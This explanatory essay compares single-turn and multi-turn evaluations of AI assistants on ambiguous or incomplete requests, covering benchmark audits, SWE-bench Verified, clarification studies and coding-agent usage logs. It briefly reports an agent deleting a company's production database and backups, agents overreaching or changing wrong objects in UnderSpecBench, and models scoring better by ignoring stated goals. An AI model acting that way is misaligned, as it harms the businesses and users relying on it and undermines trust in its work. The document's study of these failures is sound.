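# Single-Turn and Multi-Turn Evaluation of AI Assistants Given Ambiguous or Incomplete Requests

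## What the two kinds of test measure

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that answers a person's requests or carries out tasks for them. Developers and researchers compare assistants by giving them the same tasks and scoring the results. These tests, also called benchmarks, evaluations or "evals", come in two main designs. In a single-turn test, the user sends one message and a grader scores whatever the assistant then does. In a multi-turn test, the user can send more than one. The later messages come from a script, a simulated user (a language model told to play the part), or a real person.

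The choice of design matters most when a request leaves something out, which happens often. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) used an automatic classifier that marked more than 23% of 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as lacking something important to a good answer. A single-turn test can put every needed detail into the first message, while a multi-turn test can leave details out and let the assistant ask for them.

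### Complete and underspecified requests

A complete request, together with its files and tools, contains everything needed to do the task as the grader expects. An underspecified request omits or leaves unclear something that affects what counts as success. Herlihy and colleagues express this idea in terms of probability. A user with a goal θ sends a query q, and the query is underspecified if more than one θ is still possible given q.

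Whether a request is complete depends on the grader, so a request can look complete and still omit a detail the grader requires. Anthropic gives an example in its engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the automatic checks look for the file at a particular path, an agent can write a good script and still fail.

Suppose someone in Chicago writes to an assistant on a Monday, "Book me a flight to Portland next Friday." The request is ambiguous, meaning that its words have several reasonable readings. Portland could be in Oregon or Maine, and "next Friday" could be four days away or eleven. The request also shows missingness, the absence of needed details, because the user gives no departure airport, time of day or fare limit. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) classifies both problems as ambiguity,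 and its example of "temporal ambiguity" is a request for the New York weather forecast that mentions no time.

Gaps also differ in what they concern. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, separate the goal (the result the user wants), the context (the people, places, inputs and other information the work depends on) and the constraints (what the assistant may do, and whose approval it needs). They took 48 tasks and wrote seven versions of each: one complete, and one ambiguous and one missing version for each kind of gap. Applied to the flight, their scheme looks roughly like this:

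| Gap | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Sort out a flight to Portland" could mean book one, hold one or list the options | "Portland, next Friday", with no word on what the assistant should produce |
| Context | Which Portland, and which Friday | No departure airport |
| Constraint | "Use the company card if that's allowed" | The employer requires approval for fares over $400, and the user never mentions it |

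Goal and context are not sharply distinct, since a different Portland also changes the result. Constraint gaps are easier to distinguish because an assistant can finish the job and still break a rule nobody told it about, so Huang and colleagues score completion and compliance separately.

Some missing details hardly affect the answer. Herlihy and colleagues call a request critically underspecified when it is difficult to answer well without the missing information, and label it "minor" when a good answer is still possible. Luo and colleagues describe a request as a set of slots, such as destination, budget and time, each of which is unfilled, filled or in conflict. An ideal assistant stops asking once every required slot is filled and no slot is in conflict. For the flight, the city and date are clearly required, and the choice of seat probably isn't. However, Luo and colleagues did not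 mark the required slots in their own data because they judged the labelling too expensive and, for open-ended requests, too uncertain.

### Turns and steps

A turn is one message from the user and the assistant's reply. An agent is an assistant that can use tools, and it may search, open files, run programs or query a database before replying. Each tool call is a step. The harness is the software that gives the model its context and tools and runs these steps.

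*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a sequence (U₁, S₁, Y₁, …, U_T, S_T, Y_T), where U is a user message, S is the series of tool calls and results that follows it, and Y is the text the assistant finally shows the user. A run is multi-turn if T is at least 2, and a turn is multi-step if it contains at least two tool calls. The two counts are independent, so a test in which a coding agent makes 200 tool calls is still single-turn if the user sends only one message.

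In *ToolTurns* (2026), the agent's commands set the boundary between turns. Within a turn, the agent makes tool calls in a loop, which it can end with either a command that delivers a final answer or one that asks the user for information. Real use also involves many steps but few turns. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, a typical session has about four turns, and each user message sets off around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100.

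Published turn counts need care, because authors use the word in incompatible ways:

- Anthropic's guide applies "multi-turn" to a coding agent's tool loop, even where the user speaks only once.
- *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) counts tool calls and their outputs as turns, which would give the 200-call coding run well over 200.
- In *ClawMark* (2026) a turn is a simulated working day, with many tool calls inside it.
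- *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a set of travel tasks, goes by what assistants do. A query is single-turn if at least four of six runs finish without a follow-up question, and multi-turn if none do. The label therefore depends partly on which models took part.

### What the assistant can do, and what each test records

An assistant with access to a booking system can handle the Portland request in about five ways. It can act on the most likely reading, presumably Portland, Oregon, the larger city. It can look the answer up, for example in the user's calendar. It can act and state the assumption it made. It can ask a clarifying question, meaning one whose answer could change what it does. It can also decline the request.

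Studies of chatbots use somewhat different lists of response types. Herlihy and colleagues add hedging, where one reply covers several cases ("if you mean Oregon…, if you mean Maine…"), and they distinguish clarifying (asking up to three questions) from interrogating (asking more than three). *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) adapts that list and adds a category for replies that discuss the problem without answering it. Neither list includes looking the answer up, which is often the best option for an agent with tools.

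Graders can examine a run's trajectory and its final state. The trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls, results and intermediate work. The final state is the condition of the database, files or other environment when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the final state shows whether the reservation exists in the database.

Now suppose the user wants Portland, Maine, where the calendar lists a wedding, and the date isn't a problem. The grader checks for a reservation to Maine.

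| The assistant… | Single-turn test | Multi-turn test |
|---|---|---|
| books Oregon without comment | Wrong reservation, so a failure | Wrong reservation at first; if the user notices and objects, the test also records whether the assistant repairs it |
| finds the wedding in the calendar and books Maine | Success; the trajectory shows the search | Success, with no question to the user |
| books Oregon and says that it assumed Oregon | Failure on the final state; the stated assumption counts only if the grader reads the trajectory | The user can correct the assumption at once, and the result depends on whether the assistant can change the booking |
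| asks "Oregon or Maine?" | No reservation; the run ends with the question unanswered | The user answers, and the test records whether the assistant uses the answer and how many questions it needed |
| declines | No reservation | No reservation, unless the user persists and the assistant resumes |

In the single-turn column, asking and declining leave the same final state, with no reservation made. Guessing and checking can also look identical, since the silent guess would have scored the same as a careful search if the user had wanted Oregon.

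A grader that reads the trajectory can recover some of this. Nobody answers the agents' questions in Huang and colleagues' tests, but the researchers log each request for clarification separately and accept that waiting for an answer can be appropriate, even though the task stays unfinished. *ClarQ-LLM* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) goes further and gives no credit for lucky guesses. In one of its tasks, a customer orders a pizza and garlic bread without giving the details. An assistant that guesses the order correctly still fails, on the grounds that guessing will not work consistently. The paper acknowledges that a wrong guess can do little harm in ordinary chat. Someone who asks about "the source of the Nile" and means the board game needs only one more sentence to correct a chatbot. Booking the wrong plane ticket may have much more serious consequences.

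### What the later turns contain

Some multi-turn tests never present an underspecified request. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early example, MT-Bench. It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories. In one, the user requests a travel blog post about Hawaii and then a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In another, the user gives a polynomial f and asks for f(2), then for an x at which f(x) = 0. The second message may rely on the first, but it sets a new subtask, and a grader can score each reply separately. Laban and colleagues call such conversations episodic.

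In a cumulative conversation, the later turns complete the first request. For the traveller, an episodic test might begin with a fully specified booking and continue with "Now find me a hotel near the airport." A cumulative test would begin with "a flight to Portland next Friday" and continue with "the one in Maine" and "nothing before noon". Laban and colleagues create such conversations by splitting a complete request into pieces and revealing at most one per turn. Each message can change the whole answer, so an assistant that booked too early may have to undo the booking. A good score on MT-Bench is evidence that a model can follow a second instruction, but much weaker evidence of how well it handles an incomplete request.

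Cumulative tests also differ in how the simulated user reveals missing details. Some simulated users volunteer them. If the traveller's second message says "Maine, by the way" regardless of what the assistant just wrote, the assistant only has to revise its response to fit the new information, and never has to notice that anything was missing. Other simulated users give a detail only when the assistant asks for it. The assistant must then notice the gap and ask the right question, since a question such as "Window or aisle?" will not reveal which Portland the traveller means.

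*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants with users who gave details only when asked. Success ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden details. When the assistant had to tailor an answer to the user's hidden preferences, success tended to fall and conversations tended to lengthen as the number of preferences rose from one to three. The models were small and are now old, so the exact figures matter less than that pattern. The difficulty lies in choosing what to ask, as in one example where a visitor to Mumbai who avoids spicy food wants restaurant recommendations. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question, while Qwen2.5-7B first asked about regional cuisines, particular dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth.

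Designers also choose how strictly the simulated user withholds information. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the user never volunteers anything and reveals only details that precisely match a question, so a broad question about the trip might draw out one detail where a talkative traveller would have given four. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), the user holds back each fact until a set point in the script or until the assistant asks. If the assistant asks for a fact that the script reserves for later, the user replies that it will come at that step. Tsaknakis and colleagues defend the withholding user as realistic, since people seldom supply all the relevant context, but they also describe it as in some sense the worst case.

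### Earlier work

Researchers tested systems in conversation well before large language models. Task-oriented dialogue systems collected the details they needed from the user to book hotels or give directions, and many kept a record of what the user had supplied. To test such systems without recruiting people for every run, researchers wrote simulated users that followed rules or templates. Luo and colleagues observe that many of these simulated users were cooperative, truthful and unchanging, so they poorly represented people who are vague or change their minds. Few datasets focused on clarifying questions. In some that did, according to Gan and colleagues, the questions needed only a yes or no answer, and the points to clarify were usually listed in advance.

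Search researchers have also tested clarifying questions. A search engine can deal with an ambiguous query by showing results for several readings on one page, which is harder to do in a conversation. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) set out the ClariQ challenge, which asked systems to rate from 1 to 4 how much a request needed clarification and then to pick a good question. The first stage used fixed data. For the request "What is Fickle Creek Farm", one stored question asked whether the user wanted the farm's location, and the stored answer was that the user wanted to know where to buy its products. The organisers added the chosen question and its answer to the original request, then scored the question by how well a search engine ranked documents. In the second stage, the best systems talked to real people and had to balance the risk of asking too many questions against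 the risk of giving irrelevant answers.

Laban and colleagues recount that early language models were evaluated on single-turn tasks because they could not hold a conversation. Benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs) required a specific answer that a program could check. Once chat assistants appeared, Zheng and colleagues argued that such scores missed much of what people liked about these assistants. They offered MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as remedies. In Chatbot Arena, people talk to two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Real users give the most natural conversations, but tests that rely on them are harder to scale and repeat. When agents began to use tools on a user's behalf, benchmarks such as tau-bench brought back the simulated user, now played by a language model. In tau-bench, the simulated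 user is a customer in retail support and airline booking.

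## The case for complete requests and autonomous work

Many widely reported tests of agents have no user to talk to. The designer tries to write a complete request, the agent works on it alone, and a program checks the result. The case for testing agents this way has four premises:

1. A failure counts against the agent only if the task said what its writer wanted.
2. Every system can get the same input.
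3. A program can check the result automatically and cheaply.
4. Many people delegate work because they do not want interruptions.

### Attributing a failure

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting a score. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded. An underspecified request breaks task validity, because a capable agent can fail by choosing a reasonable interpretation that the grader was not designed to accept.

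Suppose an agent picks the intended reading of a request with probability q and, when it does, completes the work with probability s. If a wrong reading always fails, the expected score is q × s. An agent that books flights perfectly but picks the wrong Portland half the time scores 50%, as does an agent that always picks the right city but gets half its bookings wrong. Their developers need to fix different problems, but can't tell which from the score alone. A complete request sets q to 1, so the score measures only s.

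Anthropic's guide, published in January 2026, turns this into advice for people who write tasks. Two experts should independently agree on whether an attempt passes, and they should be able to pass the task themselves. Everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. The guide's example of a script with no stated file path comes from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a command line. Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution, a known answer that passes every check. This proves that the task is solvable, but not that the grader would accept a different correct answer. If a frontier model fails a task on all of many attempts, Anthropic considers a flawed task more likely than an incapable model.

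Faults like these can change scores greatly. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and then 95% after researchers fixed several bugs and gave it a less restrictive harness. The bugs included ambiguous instructions and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", so it is unclear how much of the gain came from clearer instructions. Anthropic also describes tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which agents were told to reach a stated score but had to exceed it to pass. Models that ignored the stated goal did better than models that followed it.

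*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, found that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 needed repair, although people and language models had reviewed them before release. In 57% of the 28, the instructions and the checks did not match. One task asked for a faster database query, but its checks also required every byte of the database file to stay unchanged, which the instructions never mentioned. After the repairs, pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%. Individual agents' scores moved by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking of 19 agents stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new rankings. Unclear tasks therefore distorted measurements of how much an agent can do more than comparisons between agents, except where two agents were close.

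### The same input and automatic checks

In a conversation, the user's second message depends on what the assistant has just written, so two assistants soon have different information. With one complete message, every system starts from the same text. Huang and colleagues rely on this even though they study incomplete requests, using the complete version of each task as a control. When an agent asks a clarifying question, they replace that run's result with the same system's average on the complete version. This lets them estimate the question's value without simulating a user's answer.

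Systems that receive the same message may still be tested under different conditions. When Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the repaired tasks, it scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in another harness, Terminus-2. Most of the gap disappeared when they raised the time limit to 32 times the original. The model could do much of the work in either harness, but it worked more slowly in Terminus-2.

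Programs that check results are fast, cheap and repeatable, and Anthropic notes that a team can run them after every change to its software. They are also why test requests often contain so much detail. Snorkel AI describes the problem in its account of *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark with deliberately brief requests. Anyone who writes a check before seeing the solution has to know exactly which commands, functions or file names the solution will use, so the request has to prescribe them. In one task, the original programmer had stored the parts of a job in a directory called "steps". The name "phases" would have worked as well, but a check written in advance would reject it, so the request would have to specify "steps". Specifying every such choice makes the check fair, but it also makes decisions that are part of the engineer's job.

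The savings come from running the checks, but good checks can be expensive to write. Zhu and colleagues note that a check that searches for the right phrase can accept an answer that negates it, or one that lists every possibility. They also cite research in which weak checks on a coding benchmark made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. A complete request does not prevent these errors, because they come from the grader.

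### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented attempt to remove unclear tasks from a benchmark concerns SWE-bench, released in 2023. Each task gives an agent a bug report or other issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. The agent writes a patch without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and must pass once the patch is applied, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

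For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any of them excluded the task. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the review excluded 68.3% in all. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified and acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, so 38.3% is probably a high estimate.

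The reviewers were looking for issues like this one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether he was missing something. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording the project's developers had chosen in a later discussion, which the agent couldn't see.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks and not just difficult ones.

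By early 2026, the best models scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. The rate for the whole benchmark was probably lower, because these tasks were the hardest for models. Still, those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, only slightly above the best scores of the time.

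OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's public tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that AI companies kept reporting scores from these benchmarks with footnotes about memorised tasks. It calls for every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, including any requirements that its tests assume without stating.

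Benchmarks outside coding have this problem too. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7%. The figure is rough, since human reviewers fully agreed with only 73% of a sample of the major findings. Mathematics had the lowest rate, 13.2%, but 65% of its major faults were in the instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that experts are the least likely to spell out their assumptions because they take the context for granted.

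OpenAI observes that the issues in SWE-bench came from human collaboration, often with long exchanges between the people reporting a problem and the people fixing it. The benchmark kept the opening message and the final tests but discarded the conversation in between, where developers had sometimes decided what the tests would require.

### When a hidden expectation remains

If the writer leaves out a requirement by mistake, q falls below 1 again, and readers of the score can't tell. An agent can then pass by a lucky guess or because it has seen the answer before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required an "edit_only" parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

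Training-data contamination is more harmful than random error. Lucky guesses should roughly even out between models over many tasks, but a model that saw a project's later code in training has an advantage on every task drawn from that project. The attribution argument then fails for successes, because a success no longer shows that the agent has the ability under test.

### What counts as complete

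Whether a request is complete also depends on what the agent can find out for itself. Huang and colleagues allow the necessary information to come from the request, general guidance, or the tools' descriptions and output. The Portland request, for instance, is close to complete if the agent can open the calendar that lists the wedding. Anthropic's two experts therefore need to see the agent's files and tools as well as its instructions.

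Reviewers may still disagree about which tasks are broken. For the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI gave AI agents access to each project's code so they could separate ambiguity that nearby code resolves from requirements that nobody could infer. A researcher made the final judgement on the agents' findings and marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken. Software engineers who reviewed the same flagged tasks put the figure at 34.1%.

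Snorkel AI proposes a rule for deciding what a grader may fairly check when the request is brief. It may check three things:

- behaviour that the request describes
- established practices in the existing code that affect how it works, such as using the project's own login system
- general good practice with no defensible alternative, such as limiting the output of a query that could return 20 million items

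The choice between "steps" and "phases" doesn't fall under any of these, so the grader has to accept both. If the rule works, a good engineer could work out everything the grader checks, so many of Snorkel AI's requests are complete in the sense used here, even though Snorkel AI calls them underspecified.

There is some evidence that the method works. When Snorkel AI presented *Senior SWE-Bench* in July 2026, agents had between them fully solved only about half of its 100 tasks, but with extra guidance they solved all but about five. Most of the tasks were therefore possible, although this doesn't prove that an agent could have inferred the guidance from the code. The method costs more and is less repeatable than automatic checks, since a second AI agent has to write new tests for each solution. Models are also improving on these brief requests. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads the benchmark's leaderboard,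 with 39.3% of its solutions both correct and acceptably written, up from a best score of 29.1% in July.

### The cost of interruption

The remaining premise is that users want autonomy. A question interrupts the person who delegated the work, while a wrong assumption can leave that person with something to fix. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said that agents lightened their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding, which gives some support to the idea that each question burdens the user. The amount of autonomy they gave an agent varied far more between developers than between kinds of work, so the premise holds only for some users, even on the same task. Many developers also stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or changed more than they had requested. The sample came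 from social media, referrals and a paid survey site, so it may not represent developers in general.

Usage data also supports the case for autonomous work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on millions of interactions. According to the technology site The Decoder, new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, and that the agent stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. However, approving a command is different from answering a question about the goal, and someone who is tired of confirming every file edit may still want the agent to ask which Portland they mean.

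Users' wish not to be interrupted is a good reason to test agents on a single message, but a weaker reason to make that message complete, because people who delegate work seldom write complete requests. Lee (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared real requests to coding agents with the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% contained little or nothing beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. Lee then rewrote benchmark tasks to resemble real requests while keeping the same correct fix. Across seven models, success fell by 6.4 points on average, and the models' ranking sometimes changed.

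Such a small drop gives some support to the case for complete requests. But it may understate the problem, because the tasks came from benchmarks that some models had partly memorised, and a model that has memorised the fix needs the details less. Lee also found that stating the desired behaviour and the reason for it made a significant difference, while details of the user's system and steps for reproducing the bug had no measurable benefit, so a long request can still omit the information that matters.

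### Testing the ability to ask separately

A complete request removes the decision of whether to ask a clarifying question, because asking would only waste time. A high score on such requests is therefore not evidence that the agent would notice missing information or handle it sensibly.

Defenders can accept this and reply that asking is a separate ability that should have its own test. A single score for both abilities would bring back the original problem, since a low result could come from poor questions or poor work. On this view, it's better to measure s with complete requests and use other tests to measure how well the agent finds the right reading. The paired tasks of Huang and colleagues already make this possible.

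I find this reply persuasive as a way of diagnosing faults, but the two abilities are hard to keep apart in practice.

An agent often discovers a gap only after it has opened the files and started work, and whether it should ask then depends on how well it can look things up. A test that presents the gap at the outset would miss this. Developers also have little reason to build agents that ask questions if their published scores come only from complete requests. Anthropic warns that testing a behaviour only where it should occur, or only where it shouldn't, produces one-sided optimisation.

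## The case for tests in which the user can answer

When a request is complete, q, the chance that the agent picks the intended reading, is 1. People who favour conversational tests reply that in real use agents often pick the wrong reading. Users' first messages leave out details, sometimes because the users have not yet decided on them. An agent that guesses these details may do the wrong task well, and the result can be hard to undo. If every test request is complete, an agent that guesses recklessly gets the same score as one that checks first, and its developers may discover the difference only after release.

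The product q × s also gives all failures the same score, however bad they are. An agent that books nothing and an agent that buys a non-refundable ticket to the wrong Portland both score zero, although only the wrong ticket costs the traveller money.

The strength of this argument depends on how people use assistants, and several research groups have now studied logs of that use.

### What first messages leave out

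The older evidence comes from chatbots. Herlihy and colleagues based their 23% figure on 600 queries. They drew these at random from English queries of at least three words, which made up about 40% of more than 10,000 conversations. One person asked for places to park near 72nd Street. Another wrote that they didn't know why a friend barely talked to them any more. The researchers checked their classifier's accuracy on synthetic queries. Many of the users had experience with prompting, so Herlihy and colleagues expected novices to leave out more. But the classifier used only the text of each query, so it could not account for information an agent with tools might look up.

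Coding logs allow a better comparison because they show both what the developer first wrote and what the developer eventually wanted. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 298 tasks from recorded conversations and the resulting code changes. For each task, a language model listed the requirements still in force at the end of the conversation and cited the messages that supported them. In 87.6% of the tasks, it cited at least one message after the first.

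Lu and colleagues also had the model write some of the task descriptions from the first message alone, then compared them with a separate list of requirements. For 20 single-session tasks, these descriptions covered 49% of the requirements, against 78% when the model had the whole record. For 34 multi-session tasks, the figures were 26% and 75%.

These were substantial jobs, since Lu and colleagues discarded any that changed fewer than 100 lines of code. They also counted a later message even if the developer only approved something the agent had proposed. Shorter exchanges are more common. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 11,579 sessions with the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and 58% contained three or fewer user messages. The 87.6% figure is therefore good evidence about larger pieces of work but weak evidence about quick requests.

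### Decisions made along the way

Some details are missing from a first message because the user has not decided them yet. In the sessions that Tang, Xu and colleagues studied, 5.9% of messages asked for something new, while 24.8% asked for changes to existing code and 7.2% redirected an assistant whose code ran but did not do what the developer wanted. Each session has only one opening message, so later messages would outnumber opening ones even if every opening were complete. Still, some later messages do show changes of mind, such as a developer asking to go back to a software library the project had used before. The sample consists of developers who saved their chats in public repositories, and two-thirds of those repositories had a single contributor.

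Lu and colleagues classified what developers did in 40 sessions in which they returned to an earlier task. Of the roles assigned to these sessions, 37% were adding new behaviour, 28% were changing or replacing an earlier requirement, and 18% were clarifying conditions. A developer who replaces a requirement after seeing the result might not have been able to state the new one at the start, even in answer to a good question. A test of how an agent handles this has to let the user speak again after seeing some work.

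Defenders of testing with complete requests can point out that Lu and colleagues turned these same sessions into complete requests. The public requests average 374 words, and an agent carries them out alone. When engineers at one company reviewed descriptions based on their own team's work, they accepted the description in all 52 reviews that reached that step. The tasks are also difficult, since the best of 12 combinations of model and harness solved 39.3% of the public tasks.

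This is a good way to turn realistic work into a repeatable test. But the description includes decisions the developer may have made only after seeing an agent's earlier attempts. The test therefore measures whether an agent can build the final design, but not whether it could have helped the developer arrive at that design.

### How often agents ask and users interrupt

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool called Entire, and had almost 18,000 by September 2026. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it was writing, and pushed back after about 46% of prompts.

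Pushback here means a correction, a rejection or a report that something doesn't work, so the 46% covers much more than misread requests. The label is also rough, because the small model that assigned it matched human experts in 79 of 100 cases on whether a message was pushback.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 16,118 episodes, across 20,574 sessions, in which a developer visibly objected to what an agent had done. The model attributed 15.4% of the episodes to an underspecified instruction and 36.5% to the agent's failure to follow a clear one, and could not determine the cause of 26.9%. Underspecification was most common when the agent had misread the developer's intent, contributing to 44% of those episodes. In one, a developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and the agent built infinite scrolling.

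The attributions are uncertain because the model matched the experts' view of the cause in only 72% of sampled cases. Still, they suggest that much of the friction in coding sessions would remain even if every request were complete. Tests with complete requests can detect an agent that ignores clear instructions.

Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent more often than it asked them questions, and they called the low rate of questions surprising. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found the reverse, with more questions than interruptions. In Anthropic's 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

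Part of the explanation may be what each study counted as a question. Anthropic published the common reasons for each kind of stop:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
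| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify an ambiguous or incomplete request, although offering the user a choice can also settle an ambiguity. Nearly a third of users' interruptions were to supply context or correct the agent.

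The samples also differ. Anthropic covered Claude Code users in general, but only one company's product, and Claude classified the sessions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them. Baumann and colleagues' data omits private company code and any session whose output the user abandoned entirely, and about 16% of it comes from Entire's own repository. The coding studies are also not fully independent of one another, because Lu and colleagues built their public tasks from SWE-chat, and Tang, Chen and colleagues took more than a quarter of their sessions from an early version of it.

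These figures don't measure whether agents ask often enough. A rate of 3% would be far too low if a quarter of turns needed a question, and too high if only 1% did. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To test whether agents ask when they should, researchers need to know what each request is missing, which means they have to remove the information themselves.

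### Planning modes and better requests

Some products already try to reduce misunderstandings. Claude Code, for example, has a planning mode in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything. One could argue that if the user can correct the plan, there is less need to test how the agent handles an incomplete request.

However, a planning mode works only if the user reads the plan and replies, so it is a form of conversation. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the command that ends planning accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupts. Users evidently treat that moment as their chance to redirect the agent. A fair test of such a product therefore needs a user who can respond to the plan, so the objection changes what the test should contain but does not weaken the case for including a user.

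Users may also learn to write fuller requests, or to store information where the agent will find it. *Programming by Chat* describes developers who keep plans in files such as TODO.md for later sessions. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) found that developers fill Cursor rules, which are files of standing instructions for the coding assistant, with project details, coding conventions, guidelines and examples. Such files work well for facts that recur from task to task. For the traveller, a standing file could hold the $400 approval limit and the usual departure airport, but probably not which Portland this trip is to.

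The case for conversational tests would be weaker if most people learned to write complete requests, but there is little sign of that so far. The rates of questions, interruptions and pushback in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, and Anthropic's experienced users interrupted more often than its new ones. However, Tang, Chen and colleagues found that visible breakdowns per user message became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, though better models could explain the drop as easily as better requests. For now, a test can include a realistic file of standing instructions and leave out only what such a file would not contain.

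### When a guess does damage

One argument for these tests is that an agent can cause harm when it acts on a wrong reading of an instruction. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, recount an incident at the software company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, but the instruction did not restrict it to that environment. It deleted the company's production database and backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

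Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench to study this kind of error. It contains 69 jobs from DevOps, the work of releasing and running software, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Each job comes in 32 wordings, which combine:

- four levels of clarity about the action the user wants
- four levels of clarity about its target, from an exact name to a phrase like "the old one"
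- two levels of possible damage, depending on whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one

The files, tools and correct action stay the same across all 32. The agents run without asking permission for each command. A program then compares the environment before and after to check whether the agent changed the right object, whether it touched a wrong one, and whether it did more than the job required.

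Across five combinations of model and harness, agents touched a wrong object or went too far in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. As a share of the runs where the agent acted at all, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%, which the paper's abstract mistakenly gives as a share of all runs. Clarity about the target mattered most:

| Outcome, among runs where the agent acted | Exact target | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
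| Did the right thing and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Changed a wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Did more than the job required | 31.4% | 87.0% |

Agents acted about equally often whatever the possible damage, in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. The share of runs in which they asked clarifying questions ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. The harness also affected how often they asked. Codex-5.1-mini did so in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

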